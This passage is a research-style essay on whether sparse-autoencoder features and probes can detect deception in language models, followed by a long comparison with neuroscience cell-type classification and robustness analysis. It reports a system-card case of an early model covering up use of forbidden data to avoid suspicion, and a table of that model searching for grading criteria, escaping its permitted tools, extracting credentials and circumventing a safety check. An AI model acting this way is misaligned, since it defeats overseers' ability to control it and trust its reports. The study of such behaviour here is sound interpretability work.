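Searching for one labelled feature may be a poor way to use a dictionary. An alternative is to train a classifier on all the features at once, using examples of lies and honest answers, so that training determines which features matter. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, did this for Gemma 2 27B with a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 features, and trained the same kinds of classifier on the raw activations from the same layer.

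The training data were 1,000 examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and the tests used four different kinds of lie. The table shows the results for logistic regression, the simplest standard classifier. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is chance.

| Kind of lie | AUROC, raw | AUROC, sparse | Recall, raw | Recall, sparse |
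|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93% | 86% |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 22% | 11% |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 32% | 29% |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.35 | 0.31 | 32% | 13% |

Classifiers using sparse features and raw activations performed about equally, and mostly badly. They beat chance only on lies about the model itself. On denials of hazardous knowledge, both tended to give lies lower scores than honest answers, so treating a low score there as evidence of honesty would be misleading.

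Moustafa and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each kind of lie, which gives better evidence that the SAE preserved the relevant information. These classifiers used activations from after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. For the four kinds of lie, the AUROCs were 0.92, 0.77, 0.61 and 0.79 on raw activations, and 0.92, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.76 on sparse features. The activations therefore contained usable information about most of these lies, and the SAE kept nearly all of it. The classifiers in the table failed mainly because they were trained on other kinds of lie.

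Recall on one kind of lie can be a poor guide to recall on another. The sparse classifier caught 86% of the lies in the first row and 11% in the second. Someone who had tested it only on the first kind would have badly overestimated how strongly its silence showed that a model wasn't telling the second kind.

### When silence does count

A detector's silence is informative when the detector has already caught known cases of the same kind. Hollinsworth and colleagues give an example with two models trained for the purpose. Both models denied having a particular hidden goal, and the transcripts gave no way to tell which one was lying. A supervised probe that reads several layers and many tokens detected 94% of the lies and falsely flagged 3% of the honest denials.

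With those figures, a negative result would lower the probability of a lie from 50% to about 6%, but only for similar denials in similar models. The probe had learned mostly from statements that contradicted something earlier in the conversation, so some detectors do carry over to new kinds of lie. But nobody would have known that this one did without testing it on models whose goals were known.

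Recall is also hard to estimate from a small number of known cases. If a feature is active on all of 20 known lies, its true recall could still plausibly be as low as 86%. For strategic deception, even 20 undisputed cases would be hard to find. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack such examples because they cannot easily rule out that apparent deception is role-play or a learned reflex. Training models to deceive does not fully solve this, since it can be just as unclear what those models believe and intend.

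Known cases can sometimes come from the same transcript. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes an early version that had been told not to read certain database records. The model wrote a search that was too broad and returned the forbidden answer. It submitted that answer and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion.

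No worrying features were active while the model wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the search was an accident. Features related to cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared, and others related to avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active during the cover-up. This later activity makes the earlier inactivity better evidence than labels alone would, because it shows that the dictionary had relevant features and that they could be active in this setting. It also shows that features with such labels can be active when a model hides something.

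The argument is still incomplete because the features responded to an answer already on the screen and to a cover-up in progress, neither of which is the same as planning a search that only looks accidental. A stronger test would use transcripts in which the model was known to have deliberately made the search too broad.

Silence from several independent detectors can also be stronger evidence against deception. Suppose each has a 54% chance of catching a lie and a 1% false-alarm rate, as in the first calculation. If two are silent, the probability of deception falls from 50% to about 18%, and if three are silent, it falls to about 9%. This works only if the detectors miss different lies. Three deception features from one dictionary, or three SAEs trained on the same text, do not meet that condition, because all three are likely to miss a kind of lie that was rare in the training text. A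 probe trained on labelled lies and a check of the model's statements against its actions are more likely to miss different lies.

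## Deception labels used as evidence about a model's mind

Researchers also draw conclusions from what happens when they turn deception features up or down. This avoids one weakness of the argument from silence, because a steered feature certainly exists, but the conclusion still depends on what the label means. In one experiment, steering such features changed whether a model claimed to be conscious, while in another experiment on the same model, steering such features did not stop it from lying.

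### Steering claims of consciousness

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) prompted models to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding their output back into their input. The prompt did not mention consciousness. After the model replied, the researchers asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. Seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models described an experience in 66% to 100% of their answers. Six of the seven almost never did so when the opening prompt asked for Roman history or for ideas about consciousness, or when there was no opening prompt. The exception, Claude 4 Opus, described an experience in every trial with no opening prompt.

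To find out whether the models were role-playing, Berg and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, for which the company Goodfire offers an SAE with labelled features. They gave it the self-focus prompt, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious and told it to answer honestly, while adding or subtracting a multiple of one feature's decoder direction. Their website gives the share of "yes" answers for six features, from ten trials at each setting.

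| Feature label | Suppressed (−0.6) | Unsteered | Amplified (+0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters pretending or feigning behavior | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions | 90% | 30% | 0% |
| The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Tactical deception and misdirection methods | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 60% | 30% | 10% |
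| Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature | 100% | 30% | 0% |

They then steered two to four of these features together, chosen at random for each trial. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed, 16% of 50 with them amplified, and 30% of ten with no steering. Most of the gap between 96% and 16% therefore comes from suppression. The fall from 30% to 16% could be chance, since only ten trials were unsteered.

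Amplifying roleplay and deception features made the model claim consciousness less often. If the model had made these claims because the prompt seemed to invite them, amplifying the features should have produced more claims, so Berg and colleagues suggest that models may instead be roleplaying when they deny being conscious. They do not conclude that the models are conscious, and they accept that the claims could be a sophisticated simulation. They also note that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as roleplay, in which case roleplay features would not reveal the imitation.

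### What the controls rule out

To test whether the features affect honesty more generally, Berg and colleagues steered them while the model answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. An AI judge rated 44% of answers truthful under suppression and 20% under amplification, and suppression gave more truthful answers in 28 of 29 categories. This is the best evidence that the features affect more than talk about consciousness. But a wrong answer is not necessarily a lie, and the paper gives no unsteered score, so the gap may come mainly from amplification making the answers worse.

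Developers train many chat models to deny being conscious, so suppression might weaken trained restrictions in general. To test this, the researchers steered the same features on prompts for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content. On a scale from 1 to 5, average scores under suppression ranged from 1.00 to 1.35, so suppression did not release other content that training discourages. The average toxicity score was higher under amplification, at 2.05 compared with 1.00 under suppression. These results count against a general loosening of restrictions, but training may have taught the model a stock denial of consciousness that works separately from its refusals.

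Steering also had no effect without the self-focus prompt. With each of the three control prompts, the model made no claims of experience, whether the features were suppressed or amplified. Berg and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect is specific to the self-focused state. It also means suppressing the features is not enough to make the model stop denying experience in an ordinary conversation.

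The paper reports no trials with unrelated features or random directions of the same size. Random directions can change how a model talks about itself. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, steered three smaller models and measured how often they gave disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". A random direction had little effect on two of them but lowered the rate by 25 percentage points in the third, Qwen 2.5 7B.

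The paper also does not report whether the six features were active when the unsteered model denied being conscious. If a feature was already at zero, subtracting its direction would push the activation the opposite way, where the feature stays at zero and its label does not apply, rather than remove a representation of deception.

### A matching label that did not control lying

DeLeeuw and colleagues steered the same model with Goodfire's tools in the snails-and-slugs version of their game. The model was secretly the Slugmaster and falsely claimed to be a Snail. It kept lying when they turned deception-related features all the way down, and when they set "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to −1 or +1. That label matches one of Berg and colleagues' six word for word, so it is probably the same feature. In the consciousness experiment, suppressing it raised the share of "yes" answers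 from 30% to 70%. Across their steering experiments, DeLeeuw and colleagues tried more than 100 deception-related features without preventing the lies. A feature for bananas did work as its label suggests, and they could use it to stop the model from mentioning bananas.

However, DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how often lies occurred at each setting, so steering may have made lies somewhat less common without their noticing. Their settings of −1 and +1 are also outside the range that Berg and colleagues chose for stability. Llama 3.3 70B can also sometimes overcome steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, it occasionally broke off partway through an off-topic answer, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the task while the steering continued.

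Features with similar labels can cause lying in other models. When Templeton and colleagues set a "secrecy or discreetness" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum, the model planned in its private notes to lie to the user and keep a secret. But a model may not need such a feature in order to lie, so suppressing it may not prevent the lie. The Slugmaster's prompt, for example, already supplies the role, the goal and a reason to lie.

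If both results for Llama hold, the "tactical deception" feature cannot be a general switch between lying and honesty, because it affects some answers that might be dishonest but not a lie that the prompt makes obvious. Another label in the table fits its feature's effect even less well. Going by the label, amplifying "instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature" should make the model hide that it is an AI. Instead, it eliminated the claims of consciousness, and typical answers when the deception features were amplified were statements like "I am a machine".

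### Honesty, persona or part of a split concept

Berg and colleagues favor the reading that the features track something related to honesty, such as whether the model is asserting what it represents as true. If so, matching features in SAEs trained with other seeds and dictionary sizes should have the same effect. Steering them should also change answers that the model represents as false, such as a denial that it knows how fraud works. Nobody appears to have published these tests or a repeat of the original steering experiment.

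The main published reply uses supervised probes instead. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) trained classifiers to detect whether a model internally treats "yes" as the true answer to a question. The training data included cases in which the model had been told to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth. On separate questions, their most reliable classifier classified Qwen3-32B's denials of knowledge about cybersecurity and fraud as untruthful, but did not do so for denials of sentience by models from three families.

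They also tried a self-focus prompt like the one in the steering experiment. In Llama 3.1 70B, it raised the average probability of answering "yes" to questions about the model's own sentience from 0.22 to 0.45, while the classifier's estimate rose only from 0.20 to 0.22. But the prompt may have confused the model in general, because on the same questions about humans, the probability of "yes" fell from 0.96 to 0.62 and the classifier's estimate fell from 0.98 to 0.54.

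Kaiser and Enderby suggest that suppressing the features may give the model a new belief that it is sentient, instead of stopping it from lying about a belief it already has. To test this, they propose running their classifiers while steering the features. If the classifiers indicated belief in sentience only under suppression, the steering would have created the belief.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, tried the same prompt on Gemini without steering. They asked each question 30 times and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. The average variation was 0.34 for questions about the model's experience and 0.19 for open philosophical questions, such as whether free will exists. The induced reports were therefore less consistent than the model's opinions on philosophy, though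 the difference could come from sampling or wording as well as indecision.

Another possibility is that the features control a style or persona. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a role-play account of language models, in which one model can play characters that claim consciousness as easily as characters that deny it. Neither answer would then be the model's own report about itself. Some answers under amplification fit this account. In one, the model calls itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", much like a robot in science fiction. Suppressing the features with labels about pretending or roleplay also had a larger effect, producing 29 claims in 30 trials, compared with 22 in 30 for the features with labels about deception. However, this grouping was made after the fact and the samples are small.

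Disclaimers about being an AI behave partly like a style. In eight small models, Maczan found that removing the chat template, the formatting that marks the turns of a conversation, lowered the rate of disclaimers from 53% to 36% and raised the rate of statements like "I feel" from 1% to 15%. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a "disclaimer direction" computed without an SAE raised disclaimers from 52% to 70%, and subtracting it lowered them to 25%. Subtracting it mostly did not produce claims of feeling, which suggests that disclaimers and claims have separate directions. A yes-or-no question about consciousness hides this difference, because a model that stops answering "no" has few other answers besides "yes".

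Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show how badly a label can predict the effect of steering. Qwen3-1.7B has a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature made disclaimers less frequent, and at the strongest setting they disappeared. At a middle setting, the answers sounded like those of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority were fully coherent. Suppressing a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we", and the answers stayed coherent. The label described the text on which the feature is normally active, but not the effects of steering it to different strengths.

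Researchers could test the persona reading on Llama 3.3 70B by computing a disclaimer direction without an SAE, removing that component from each feature's decoder direction, and steering with the remainder. If the effect disappeared, both for these features and for matching features from SAEs trained with other seeds, the features would have been acting through style. Nobody appears to have done this either. The persona reading fits the published results most easily, because it does not imply that suppressing the features should stop the Slugmaster from lying.

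The dictionary may also have split one deception concept into several of these features, so that suppressing one leaves others to support the lie. This could be tested by suppressing all of them together in the game, and separately by suppressing a single broad deception feature from a smaller dictionary. If either stopped the lying, the earlier failure would have come from how the dictionary split the concept.

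This test also appears to be unpublished for SAEs on Llama 3.3 70B, but research on transcoders provides related evidence. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) identified ten connected deception features. Steering "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information" together had a significantly stronger effect than control groups, in both directions. None of the 28 pairs from the other eight features did.

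Joint steering can also damage a model in ways that single-feature steering does not. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in Qwen3-1.7B that they could suppress individually without harming unrelated tasks. Suppressing all three together filled some recipes and tyre-changing instructions with placeholder text, in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. If joint suppression stopped the Slugmaster from lying, researchers would also have to check that the model could still play the game.

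### Features active while Claude Mythos Preview broke rules

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview uses labels mainly to interpret naturally active features. Anthropic trained one SAE on a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It used a version of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

An automated pipeline built contrasting examples for concepts chosen in advance and found matching features. The concepts included deception, unsafe behavior, distress and cheating on a task's scoring. The researchers added features they had noticed in individual transcripts. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, and groups were removed if the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People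 then reviewed the most worrying cases.

| Active features | What the model was doing |
|---|---|
| "Strategic manipulation" | Searching the file system for the grading criteria of its task |
| "Snooping and stealthy investigation", "security bypass" | Opening an application finder to run commands outside its permitted tools |
| "Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" | Emptying files because it had no tool to delete them |
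| "Unsafe and risky code" | Trying to extract login credentials from another program's memory |
| "Policy violation", several secrecy features | Planning a way around a safety check that had blocked a permission |

Each feature would flag about 1% of transcripts like those in the calibration set, whatever its label. The evidence therefore depends on how well the label fits the transcript, and the card does not give the number of harmless transcripts that the same features flagged.

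Anthropic does not always take the labels at face value. In the last case, it also used an "activation verbalizer", a model trained to describe activations in words, which can make up details. The verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate, and Anthropic concludes that the features tracked that the model was circumventing a check, but not a belief that this was wrong. In the file-emptying case, Anthropic reports no verbalizer descriptions and says the model internally represented its action as morally wrong. The tool was missing because of a bug, and the model's solution was valid, so "guilt" may be too strong a label there as well.

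Steering results make the labels even harder to interpret. Anthropic resampled the credential search while steering the feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". Subtracting the feature made the search less common because the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it also made the search less common, but because the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, and only stronger amplification led to refusal.

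Anthropic explains this by proposing that its "transgressive action" features represent both the content of a forbidden action and a negative judgment of it. On this account, slight amplification makes the action more salient and can make it more likely, while strong amplification triggers guilt or refusal. Anthropic supports this by reporting that the ten emotion directions most similar to "unsafe and risky code" are all negative and intense, the closest being "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged".

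But the highest of these cosine similarities is 0.13, so each emotion direction accounts for less than 2% of the feature direction's squared length. A small component can still matter, and Anthropic could test whether this one does by removing the emotional part and steering with the rest. If strong amplification then increased the credential search instead of causing refusals, that would support the explanation. The card does not report this test, or a comparison with a second SAE that might have separate features for the action and the judgment.

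Amplifying deception features led to worse TruthfulQA performance than suppressing them, which is evidence against one possible explanation for part of the consciousness result. A dual role could explain it if amplification made the model more likely to avoid misleading statements, and so more likely to deny being conscious. But that should also have improved its TruthfulQA performance.

Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training. A label that passes a steering test on one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the feature's direction and top examples stay the same.

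## Lumping and splitting in the classification of brain cells

Anthropic proposes that its "transgressive action" features represent both a forbidden action and a negative judgment of it. If so, an analyst could reasonably want two features instead of one. Biologists have long disagreed over choices like this, and they call people who prefer a few broad categories "lumpers" and those who prefer many narrow ones "splitters". Neuroscientists face the same choice when they sort brain cells into types. Like SAE researchers, they start with thousands of numbers per item and use an algorithm whose settings affect how many categories it produces. But they can often check a category against measurements that the algorithm never used.

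### How gene activity becomes a list of types

Nearly all the cells in a mouse have the same genes, but they differ in which genes they use. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures this by counting the RNA copies a cell has made of each gene. This produces a long list of numbers for each cell, much like a language model's activation for each token. Tasic, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas*, detected about 9,500 genes in a typical cell from the mouse cortex.

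They first picked the genes whose activity varied most between cells and condensed them into at most 20 dimensions. An algorithm then grouped nearby cells into clusters, and the researchers compared each cluster with its two nearest neighbours. A gene counted as distinguishing two clusters if its activity differed more than twofold, the difference was statistically significant, and far more cells used it in one cluster than in the other. If 80% of the cells in one cluster used the gene, for example, fewer than 24% in the other could do so. The score for a pair of clusters was

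$$\sum_g \min\left(20,\; -\log_{10} p_g\right)$$

The sum covers the distinguishing genes, and *p* measures how likely the difference in gene *g* would be by chance. Two clusters stayed separate only if their score exceeded 150. Since each gene adds at most 20, they needed at least eight distinguishing genes. The researchers merged clusters that failed this test, along with any that had fewer than four cells. They then repeated the procedure inside each remaining cluster until no further split passed.

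They repeated this procedure 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the cells, and built the final clusters from how often each pair of cells landed in the same cluster. This is a little like retraining an SAE with many seeds, except that agreement between runs is part of how they define a type.

Nothing in biology fixes the threshold at 150. When Tasic and colleagues lowered it to 80 for 2,880 inhibitory neurons of the Sst family, they got more types, and when they raised it to 300, they got fewer. Several types found at the standard threshold probably reflect temporary states as well as lasting identities, because they had unusually high or low activity in genes that respond when mice kept in the dark see light. The researchers consider detecting such states an advantage, but someone who wants to count permanent types may not.

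### More data, more types, and one case of fewer

The number of reported types has grown quickly. *Adult Mouse Cortical Cell Taxonomy Revealed by Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (Tasic, 2016) reported 49 types in the visual cortex. The 2018 study found 133, but it also covered a second area, involved in planning movement. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to the whole mouse brain.

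| Study | Tissue | Cells analysed | Types or clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasic | Visual cortex | 1,679 | 49 |
| Tasic and colleagues | Visual cortex and a motor area | 23,822 | 133, of which 111 in visual cortex |
| Yao and colleagues | Whole brain | About 4 million | 5,322 |

For the visual cortex alone, the count therefore went from 49 to 111 in two years. The 2018 total also grew before publication. An earlier abstract of the study gives 116 types from 21,749 cells, and the published version had 17 more types with about 10% more cells. The added cells may not be the only reason, since the analysis could have changed as well.

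Some of the growth comes from filling gaps. The 2016 survey missed a group of neurons in layer 5 of the cortex because it relied on a strain of mice whose fluorescent marker for layer-5 cells does not label that group. The web-text dictionary for Qwen had a similar problem because its training text contained few harmful requests.

Other growth comes from greater statistical power. The 2016 survey read a median of 8.7 million RNA fragments per cell. When the researchers kept only 100,000 per cell, they found 35 types instead of 49. Lowering the minimum number of cells per type gave them more subtypes. Larger samples also make *p* smaller for a given difference in gene activity, so a distinction that fails the test in a small sample can pass in a large one.

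More data can also remove a boundary. The 2016 survey divided the neurons of layer 4 into three types, with many cells in between. In 2018, the same kind of analysis, with better gene detection and about 1,400 layer 4 neurons, produced a single type whose gene activity changed gradually from one end to the other. The two ends differed about as much as this type did from a neighbouring type in layer 5, but the researchers found no way to divide it that met their criteria.

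The researchers checked this by training a classifier on 50 cells from each end and applying it to the rest. The classifier's probabilities were spread fairly evenly, whereas if the ends were separate types, nearly every remaining cell should have clearly belonged to one or the other. When they compared the layer-4 cells with a more distant type in layer 5, the probabilities fell into two distinct groups. In deciding whether to split two groups, it therefore matters more whether there are many cells in between than how different the groups are.

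### Four levels and some adjustments by hand

Yao and colleagues arranged their 5,322 clusters into 1,201 supertypes, 338 subclasses and 34 classes. They formed these broader levels by grouping the clusters using only 534 genes for transcription factors, the proteins that switch other genes on and off. They chose these genes over the full set of 8,460 markers because the results agreed better with existing knowledge of where cells are and how they develop.

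A resolution setting controlled how many groups the algorithm produced. A setting of 0.2 gave 48 groups, which became the draft classes, and a setting of 8 gave 240, which became the draft subclasses. The researchers then split and merged groups by hand to reach 34 classes and 338 subclasses. They had also lowered the separation threshold from 150 to 80 for one class of non-neuronal cells and a few hindbrain clusters, because maps of the brain showed variation that the first clusters had missed.

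These decisions are reasonable, but they make it hard to treat the count of 338 subclasses as a measurement of the brain. The broader levels were more robust in one test. The researchers hid a fifth of the cells and assigned each to the closest type, with a median accuracy of 98% for subclasses and 87% for clusters. This shows that the categories can be distinguished in the data that produced them, but not that they matter to how the brain works. Yao and colleagues warn that some clusters may not be true cell types.

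### Checking types against shape, firing and wiring

A better test is whether cells in the same cluster share properties that the clustering did not use. The mouse retina is the strongest case. Its bipolar cells relay signals from the light receptors, and anatomists had sorted them by shape long before anyone could sequence single cells. When researchers clustered these cells by gene activity in 2016, they recovered every known type and found two more, for a total of 15.

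Researchers can also use the spacing of cells in the retina to check for both lumping and splitting. Cells of many retinal types sit at regular distances from others of their own type, so that each type covers the whole visual field. Lumping two such types together makes the spacing irregular, and splitting one type leaves gaps in the coverage of each new group.

The cortex has no such regular pattern, but its neurons send fibres to different places. Tasic and colleagues injected various brain regions with viruses that travelled back along the fibres and marked the cells the fibres came from. They then clustered the marked cells without using the injection sites. Of three types of layer-5 output neuron in the motor area, two projected to the thalamus and one to the medulla. An accompanying study linked the thalamus group to planning movements and the medulla group to carrying them out. This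 supports the boundary between the two groups, but not the one between the two types that project to the thalamus.

The most direct method for shape and electrical behavior is Patch-seq, which takes all the measurements from the same cell. A researcher records the neuron's response to pulses of current, fills it with a dye that reveals its shape, and extracts its RNA. In *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020) used Patch-seq to match 1,227 neurons to 77 of the 90 neuronal types known from gene activity in that area.

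Most of the broad families were easy to tell apart by firing alone. For example, neurons of the Pvalb family fire rapidly, while those of the Sst family tend to rebound after an inhibitory pulse. Two families of excitatory neurons, however, overlapped heavily.

Types within a family mostly did not form separate groups. In the Vip family, the speed at which a neuron's voltage responds to current changed gradually from one type to the next. Across 200 pairs of types from the same family, the distance in gene activity had a correlation of 0.60 with the distance in electrical behavior. So the differences in gene activity within a family are real and affect how the cells work, but the boundaries between types have little support.

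Requiring several kinds of evidence to agree can reduce the number of cell types. Tasic and colleagues found 61 inhibitory types from gene activity alone, nearly all of them present in the visual cortex. In 2020, Gouwens and colleagues applied Patch-seq to more than 4,200 inhibitory neurons in the visual cortex and defined 28 types that were consistent in gene activity, shape and firing.

Researchers also check whether types reappear in other datasets. Tasic and colleagues assigned the cells from the 2016 survey to their new types, and the new cells to the old types, and found that the two lists corresponded well. A tool called MetaNeighbor systematically tests how well labelled cells in one dataset predict the labels in another. *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* combines data from mice, marmosets and humans, including measurements of both RNA and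 chemical marks on DNA. A type that was an artefact of one laboratory or method would be unlikely to reappear in all of these comparisons.

However, evidence for a classification is not independent if it was also used to make the classification. Yao and colleagues found that every subclass has its own characteristic location in the brain, which they take as strong support for their classification. But they had consulted maps of cell locations when they adjusted the subclasses, refined some clusters and discarded others as noise. Location is therefore weaker evidence for the boundaries they drew using the maps, though it is still good evidence for the many they drew from gene activity alone.

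### Mechanisms and the choice of where to split

None of these tests determines how much agreement is needed to call a group of cells a type. In *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types*, Yuste and colleagues (2020) propose that neuroscientists agree on a shared hierarchy with standard names and a probabilistic definition of a type. A probabilistic definition suits the cortex because a cell can belong mostly to one type and partly to a neighbouring type, as about 11% of the cells in the 2018 study did. A common standard would make results easier to compare, but it would not show that its types match natural divisions between cells.

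The philosopher Richard Boyd's homeostatic property cluster theory may offer a more objective answer. It defines a natural kind as a group of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Members need not share every property, so the theory allows exceptions and blurred boundaries. For neurons, the mechanism might be a set of transcription factors that maintains a cell's shape, firing and chemistry. Yao and colleagues found that transcription factors distinguish cell types across the brain better than other groups of genes do. This fits the theory, but their data show only a correlation.

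The theory suggests that a cluster should be split if different mechanisms produce different parts of it, and that two supposed kinds should be lumped together if one mechanism produces both. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that this rule cannot remove human choice, because people's interests partly determine which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms count as the same, and where a mechanism begins and ends.

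Neurogliaform cells, a group of inhibitory neurons, illustrate the problem. Most of those in the cortex come from one region of the embryonic brain, but a type called Lamp5-Lhx6 appears to come from another. Earlier researchers had suggested that some Lamp5-Lhx6 cells were a second kind of chandelier cell, a different inhibitory neuron. Tasic and colleagues found that their gene activity most resembles that of neurogliaform cells, and Scala and colleagues found that they are also shaped like neurogliaform cells.

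If we classify cells by the mechanism that generates them in the embryo, Lamp5-Lhx6 cells should be separate from the other neurogliaform cells. If we classify them by whatever maintains the adult cell's form and firing, there is a good case for lumping them together. Someone studying a developmental disorder may need the first classification and someone simulating a circuit may prefer the second, even if they agree on all the facts about the cells.

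Defenders of the property cluster view can reply that it never required each kind to have a single mechanism. Several mechanisms may sustain one cluster together, so discovering a second does not force a split. This makes the rule less rigid, but people still have to choose which mechanisms to count. The result is not arbitrary, because once someone asks whether a neuron sends its fibres to the thalamus or the medulla, the answer does not depend on anyone's interests.

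*Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (de Canson, 2026) defends the homeostatic property cluster view for diseases, where the underlying disease process is the mechanism that makes symptoms, test results and responses to treatment occur together. *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems* (Serpico and Guala, 2025) shifts attention from what maintains a kind's properties to how they develop over time. Serpico and Guala argue that this better explains the gaps between kinds, but still leave a role for practical aims and values. For neurons, their approach would give more weight to embryonic history, though neurogliaform cells show that different histories can lead to much the same adult form.

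### How far the comparison extends to features

In a comparison with SAEs, a cell corresponds to the activation on one token, and a cell type corresponds to a feature. The three layer-4 types that became one resemble features that divide a circle into arcs. Each type or feature has recognisable members and a plausible label, but its edges could have been elsewhere. To adapt the layer-4 test to features, an analyst could train a classifier on the clearest examples of two neighbouring features and see whether the remaining examples fall into two groups or spread out between them.

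Neuroscientists can also use a broader category when a narrow one is doubtful. A neuron of an uncertain Sst type is usually still an Sst neuron, because every cluster in a nested taxonomy belongs to a subclass, and splitting a cluster leaves its cells in that subclass. An ordinary SAE does not guarantee that a general feature activates wherever a more specific one does. When the feature for "short" absorbed the "starts with S" direction, the general feature stopped activating on that word.

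This difference arises partly because a cell normally gets one place in the taxonomy, while an SAE reconstructs an activation as a sum of many features. Redrawing the boundary between two types of Sst neuron doesn't change how Vip neurons are classified, but adding or removing an SAE feature can change what the other features have to reconstruct, and therefore what they learn. An SAE feature depends more on its neighbors than a cell type does, even when its label sounds just as definite.

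Cells also exist before anyone classifies them. If a new analysis moves a neuron from one type to another, researchers can still study that neuron's shape or connections. Tokens and activations are just as countable, so researchers can compare two dictionaries on the same text. But a feature's direction is a product of SAE training. If a feature doesn't reappear with another seed, researchers have no separate object to examine, only the activations that both dictionaries describe.

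A feature's label is based on the feature's activations. The feature's effects on the model's output are closer to an independent measurement, because the usual SAE training does not use them. But they are less separate from the feature than a neuron's shape is from its RNA, because the experimenter produces them by adding or removing the learned direction.

The number of cells also limits how finely they can be split into types, since each type must contain at least one cell. The mouse visual cortex has about a million cells, roughly half of them neurons. A dictionary has no comparable limit, because researchers can always add features and train on more text.

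Finally, cells have a developmental history that does not depend on how anyone clusters them. A feature's history begins with the random starting weights of an SAE, usually after the language model has been trained. The closest counterpart to embryonic development is the training of the language model. Researchers could use supervised probes on saved versions of the model to find when it began to represent each of two properties. If the model acquired them at different times, researchers would have a reason, independent of the SAE's settings, to keep separate features for them.

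## What agreement across methods can establish

Neuroscientists trust a cell type more when gene activity, shape and firing all pick out the same cells. Philosophers of science call this robustness analysis, which means checking whether a result survives changes in the assumptions and methods that produced it. SAE researchers use it whenever they retrain a dictionary and look for the same feature. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods could all be wrong for the same reason.

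### From ecology to a test of what is real

Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that a faithful model of an ecosystem would have too many equations to solve or understand. Ecologists therefore simplify, but then they cannot easily tell whether a result comes from nature or from the simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He called a result that these models agree on a "robust theorem", because the agreement suggests that the result does not depend on any one model's simplifications.

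One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. The claim holds in a model with a few distinct habitats, a model where conditions vary continuously, and a model that adds the rules of inheritance for a single gene.

In a second example, two models agreed because they shared a flaw. Both implied that species with a higher natural growth rate have smaller average populations. In both, the parameter that sets the growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, which nobody had intended. When Levins added a term for outside predators to the simpler model, the result could reverse.

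Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, made robustness a general criterion of what is real. For example, we believe a table is real partly because sight and touch agree about where its edges are. Wimsatt's procedure is to detect or derive something in several independent ways, look for what stays the same, find out how far the agreement extends, and explain any disagreement.

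Simple arithmetic shows why agreement across methods is appealing. Suppose each step of an argument has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. If a conclusion needs *m* steps, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. If *m* independent one-step arguments each support the conclusion, the probability that they all fail is *p*^*m*. With *p* at 10% and *m* at 3, the chain fails 27% of the time, while the three separate arguments all fail 0.1% of the time.

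The second figure is correct only if the arguments fail independently. If all three rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and they all fail when it is, the probability that they all fail is at least 5%, however many arguments with the same assumption one adds. Wimsatt calls the result of wrongly assuming independence "illusory robustness". In psychology, for example, scores for different personality traits can correlate just because the tests use the same method.

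Real things can also fail a robustness test. Wimsatt describes how scientists sharpened pictures of Mars by combining many images to average out random noise. The procedure also erased Mars's moon Deimos, because the moon was in a different place in each image. The scientists knew Deimos existed, so they could adjust the procedure to find it. Without that knowledge, they might have dismissed it as noise.

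### Whether agreement between false models is evidence

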